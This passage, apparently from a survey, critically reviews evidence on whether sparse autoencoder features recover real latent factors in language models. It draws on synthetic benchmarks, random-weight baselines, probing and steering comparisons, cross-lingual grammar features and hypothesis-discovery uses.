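Isolating an intention by averaging would require two groups of messages that match in topic and style but differ in purpose, such as sincere and manipulative requests for the same favour. Identical texts give identical activations, so the difference between the two groups' mean activations could contain only the signs of manipulation that appear in the text.

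## Do the recovered factors match real ones?

A method can rebuild activations accurately from features that are easy to describe and still miss the factors that produced the text. With artificial data, researchers choose the factors themselves, so they can compare them directly with what the method learns. In real language models the true factors are unknown, so researchers instead compare trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with partly random ones, or with simpler tools for the same task.

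### Activations built from known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations as

x = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is a feature's direction, cᵢ is its strength, and bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. On average, 20 features were active at once. The researchers then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

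When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAEs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%.

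TopK's near-perfect score means that the equal-frequency data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other designs failed because of how they learn. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features leaves fewer alternative solutions. The limit doesn't match these data, in which the true number usually varied between about 15 and 25.

The percentages in the realistic version are low partly because every feature counts equally. The SAEs mainly found the most common features. At the frequencies used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The low percentages therefore matter much more to someone looking for a rare factor, such as an intention to deceive, than to someone looking for a common one, such as tense.

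The test also has unusually many features for its number of dimensions. By the earlier formula k log(m/k), storing 3,200 features with 20 active at a time takes roughly 100 dimensions, which is all the test has. Making the features linearly readable takes roughly k² log m, or about 3,200 dimensions. An SAE's encoder is nearly linear, so it can't read the features' strengths cleanly in this test. It might do better in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

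*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its parent is. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than the model has factors. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting when its matched true features were active. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in linear form but the SAEs recovered it imperfectly.

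Matryoshka came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests but last among the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues ran on the SynthSAEBench data. In Korznikov's tests with 20 active features, Matryoshka's average similarity to the true directions was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test. The teams used different training settings and scores, so a ranking from one artificial benchmark is a poor reason to choose a design.

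The studies do agree that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested matching pursuit, a design that selects one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before selecting the next. It had the best reconstruction of all the designs but recovered the true features poorly. When they packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce its error.

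### Features that match a grammar

The rules of an artificial language are known, but a trained network may represent them in any way that works. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three such languages. One was prefix arithmetic, which puts each operator before the expressions it applies to. After "plus times 3", for example, the text needs two more expressions, one to complete the multiplication and one to complete the addition. To write valid text, a model must keep track of how many expressions are still needed.

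One SAE feature was active exactly when one more expression was needed. Menon and colleagues fixed it at its largest value, at zero and at its largest negative value while the model completed unfinished texts. The model wrote the correct number of expressions every time, even when it needed eight. Changing features for adjectives in a simplified form of English also had essentially no effect.

The model may store the count in several places, so that changing one feature leaves enough information about the count elsewhere. Or the SAE may have found a by-product of the count that later layers don't use. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but under either one, a feature can match a true variable very closely without controlling the behaviour that depends on that variable.

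These were small SAEs with at most 1,024 features, and the results varied greatly with details such as normalisation. Menon and colleagues also tried adding a training term that pairs tokens from the same sequence, assuming that such tokens share latent factors. They report that this often produced features that did affect the output. T-SAEs later used a similar assumption to separate slow features from fast ones.

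### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real language models. They reasoned that if a benchmark measures whether an SAE has learned real features, an SAE with random parts should do badly on it. They built three such versions:

- A **frozen decoder** has random feature directions that never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
- A **frozen encoder** has random encoder weights, while the thresholds and the directions learn.
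- A **soft-frozen decoder** has directions that can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active per token, on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
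| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the other two come from the soft-frozen one, and no single version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder in the table also had an advantage, because its directions were drawn to follow the overall spread of real activations.

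The probing gap is too small to interpret. Chanin ran the same benchmark repeatedly on one unchanged SAE and found that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Across all their models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

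The editing score needs even more careful interpretation, because an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. To change the country the model gives for Paris, for example, the test replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. Doing nothing fails completely on the first part and succeeds completely on the second.

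On that scale, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to useless, while the trained SAE's 0.72 reflects a real effect. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so even the trained SAEs hardly worked there. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and was exactly at chance on probing, but scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

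The probing and interpretability results still seriously weaken the usual evidence that features match real factors. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any label by chance, well enough to produce a respectable probing score. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features also had interpretability scores above 0.7, although random weights largely determined when they were active. A random direction can still pick out similar tokens, because activations for similar tokens lie close together. Korznikov and colleagues also cite work by Heap and colleagues that found interpretable features in transformers with random weights. A feature with a good description may therefore reflect regularities in the text that are preserved even without training.

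### What a soft-frozen feature can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but a cosine of 0.8 leaves more freedom than it may seem to. If d₀ is the starting direction, a learned direction at the limit has the form

d = 0.8d₀ + 0.6u

where u can be any direction of length one perpendicular to d₀. Training can point u almost exactly at a true feature, which gives d a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this is about 29 times what chance would give.

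Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that a random starting direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given true feature. This correctly rules out a close match before training, but not partial matches that training creates or groups of features that share a learned part. If four features start from unrelated directions and each moves towards the same true feature, their sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with it. The editing test can change many features together, so it could benefit from such groups.

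They also tried stricter limits. In this table, "free part" is the length available for u, and the first row is for a fully frozen decoder with uniformly random directions.

| Minimum cosine | Free part | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
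| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | Any | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the probing and editing scores drop between the 0.80 and 0.95 settings, but the first row supports a different conclusion for editing. Letting directions move even slightly raised the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68 and the variance explained from 0.43 to 0.69, so the small learned part contributes substantially to both. The soft-frozen SAE is better described as a constrained SAE than as a random one. Probing didn't improve with the same freedom, which suggests that it measures something other than how well the directions match.

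The encoder can also learn freely in both the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen versions. This matters because probing and interpretability depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines.

Even ordinary SAEs may retain much of their random initialization. In one JumpReLU SAE, most directions still had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8 or more with their starting values after 10% of training, although reconstruction was already close to its final level. If this similarity persists through training, it could partly explain why SAEs with different starting weights learn different features.

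### Plain probes

If SAE features match real factors, they should make those factors easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, which Liu, Gao and colleagues later used for ConCA. The tasks included recognising basketball players' names, happy tweets and front-page headlines. They compared plain probes, which used the activation at a text's last token, with SAE probes, which used up to 128 SAE features at the same token.

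In one test, an imagined practitioner tries several methods and keeps whichever works best on validation data. With SAE probes added to the options, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance on new data fell slightly. This isn't very surprising when data is plentiful, because an activation contains all the information in its SAE features and more.

Training on few examples is a more revealing test, because a classifier with access to the right factor would only have to find one feature, while a plain probe would have to learn a direction in thousands of dimensions. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024, and separately tried unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They also generally did worse on eight datasets whose test texts differed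 from the training texts, for instance in language.

In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the SAE had a suitable feature, but the probe failed on changed texts because the usual method of choosing features added irrelevant ones. Of the eight features the probe used, one responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to materials used in scientific experiments. When another language model ranked the features by the relevance of their descriptions, a probe with only the top one did better on the changed texts.

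### Steering and its simple rivals

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A language-model judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning also beat SAE steering. On a separate detection task with 500 concepts, four simple methods did better than the SAE.

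In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own negative results on practical tasks and said it would give SAE research lower priority. Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It's the right baseline for someone who only wants a certain output, but the comparison is less relevant to whether a feature represents a concept.

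Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench used poorly chosen features. They selected their own using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. For each tag, they looked for an SAE feature that was often active in posts with the tag and rarely active in others, and they kept the 50 best matches on each site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all features.

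With these changes, steering the chat version of Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but prompting still did better. The features worked almost as well when Jørgensen and Hansen left out a selection step that estimates each feature's effect on the output. A close match with human labels was therefore a good guide to a feature's causal effect here, unlike in Menon and colleagues' experiments.

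The comparison with LoRA is uneven. AxBench starts with a concept and looks for a feature, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which a well-matched feature existed. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, which seem to be harder, since prompting also did worse on them. The results show that some SAE features work well for steering a model toward the topics they appear to represent, but not that an SAE has such a feature for any topic one might want.

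The comparisons of T-SAE steering described earlier also adjusted the strength, but they used other SAEs as rivals instead of prompting or fine-tuning.

### Grammar shared across languages

Some of the best positive evidence concerns grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B in 23 languages. For each language, they trained probes for properties such as tense, gender and number, then found the 32 SAE features that most influenced each probe. Up to 50% of these features were the same across languages. For two languages, that would mean about 21 of each language's 32, or 21 of 43 distinct features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

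A feature that responds to the past tense in both Turkish and English is hard to explain as word recognition, since the past tense looks completely different in the two languages. Comparing languages separates a grammatical factor from particular words, much as averaging over translations isolates meaning. The SAEs were also trained mainly on English text, not on data balanced across languages.

In Llama, removing every feature that at least two languages shared reduced the probes' accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. These results only show which features the probes use, and the model may use different ones. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed the features while the model translated sentences. They report that they could alter the tense, gender or number of the translation with few side effects, which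 is direct evidence that the features play a causal role in the output.

The match between features and factors is still not one to one. Each probe depended on a set of features, and the sets for "masculine" and "singular" shared 40.6% of their features, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of concepts. Many languages express gender and number with a single ending, so the overlap makes sense, but it means the SAE hasn't fully separated the two.

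Simpler features, which are active on only one word and its variants, can be tested on a much larger scale. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted such features in several models. In 178 of 208 combinations of SAE and layer, deletion significantly lowered the model's score for the feature's word. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had selected features whose directions resembled the model's own vector for that word.

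Cho and colleagues also compared SAE collections. With features from one public collection, LlamaScope, the word returned almost to its original rank among the model's predictions in 96% to 98% of cases. Features from the GemmaScope and BatchTopK collections were harder to replace. The differences persisted between SAEs on the same language model, and the type of activation function did not explain them. A feature's apparent importance therefore depends partly on how the SAE was trained, even for something as simple as the identity of a word.

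### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In their position paper, Peng and colleagues argue that probing and steering benchmarks test SAEs on the wrong task. In both, the researcher names a concept in advance, and many other methods can then detect or promote it. An SAE is more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, because it provides a long list of candidates.

Movva and colleagues developed a method for finding out what makes people click on news headlines. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on vectors that represent whole headlines, select the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model or using topic models did,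 and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

Another example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who used close relatives of SAEs to study how a model writes rhymes. After the model wrote a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before it began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and experiments that intervened on the model supported this. A researcher who had not thought of planning would have had no reason to train a probe for it.

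Errors also matter less in discovery, because a researcher who uses a feature to form the hypothesis that a concept predicts clicks can then label the headlines for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. The T-SAE study of preference data used this approach.

This is a convincing defence of SAEs as research tools, but it is not evidence that they recover latent factors, because a feature that mixes two factors can still suggest a true hypothesis. A fair test would repeat the task with an SAE whose decoder or encoder is frozen at random values. If its features suggested equally good hypotheses, most of the benefit would come from a large collection of text patterns and a language model to describe them.

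### The time-aware methods

The random-baseline, AxBench and plain-probe comparisons described here did not include T-SAEs, TFA or Persistent SAEs. The time-aware method of Song and colleagues was tested for recovery, but only on data from the kind of process it assumes. Menon and colleagues' term for pairs of tokens was also tested, but only on artificial languages.

SynthSAEBench draws every activation independently, so it can't fill this gap in its present form. It would give a T-SAE no related neighbours to compare and TFA no context to predict from. A suitable benchmark would generate whole sequences in which some known factors last for hundreds of tokens and others for one or two, with grammatical and semantic factors in both groups.

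Random baselines are especially important for T-SAEs. The contrastive term acts on the strengths that the encoder produces, so an encoder might learn smooth strengths even if the feature directions were random. If a T-SAE with a frozen random decoder identified exam questions as well as a fully trained one, the trained one's success would be weak evidence that its directions match anything in the language model.

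A test of persistent SAEs has come closest to such a control. In it, their slowest features identified a text's subject better than random ordinary features with a running average added. A frozen decoder would be a stricter comparison. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on a single GPU, so teams that propose new designs should easily be able to run these controls.
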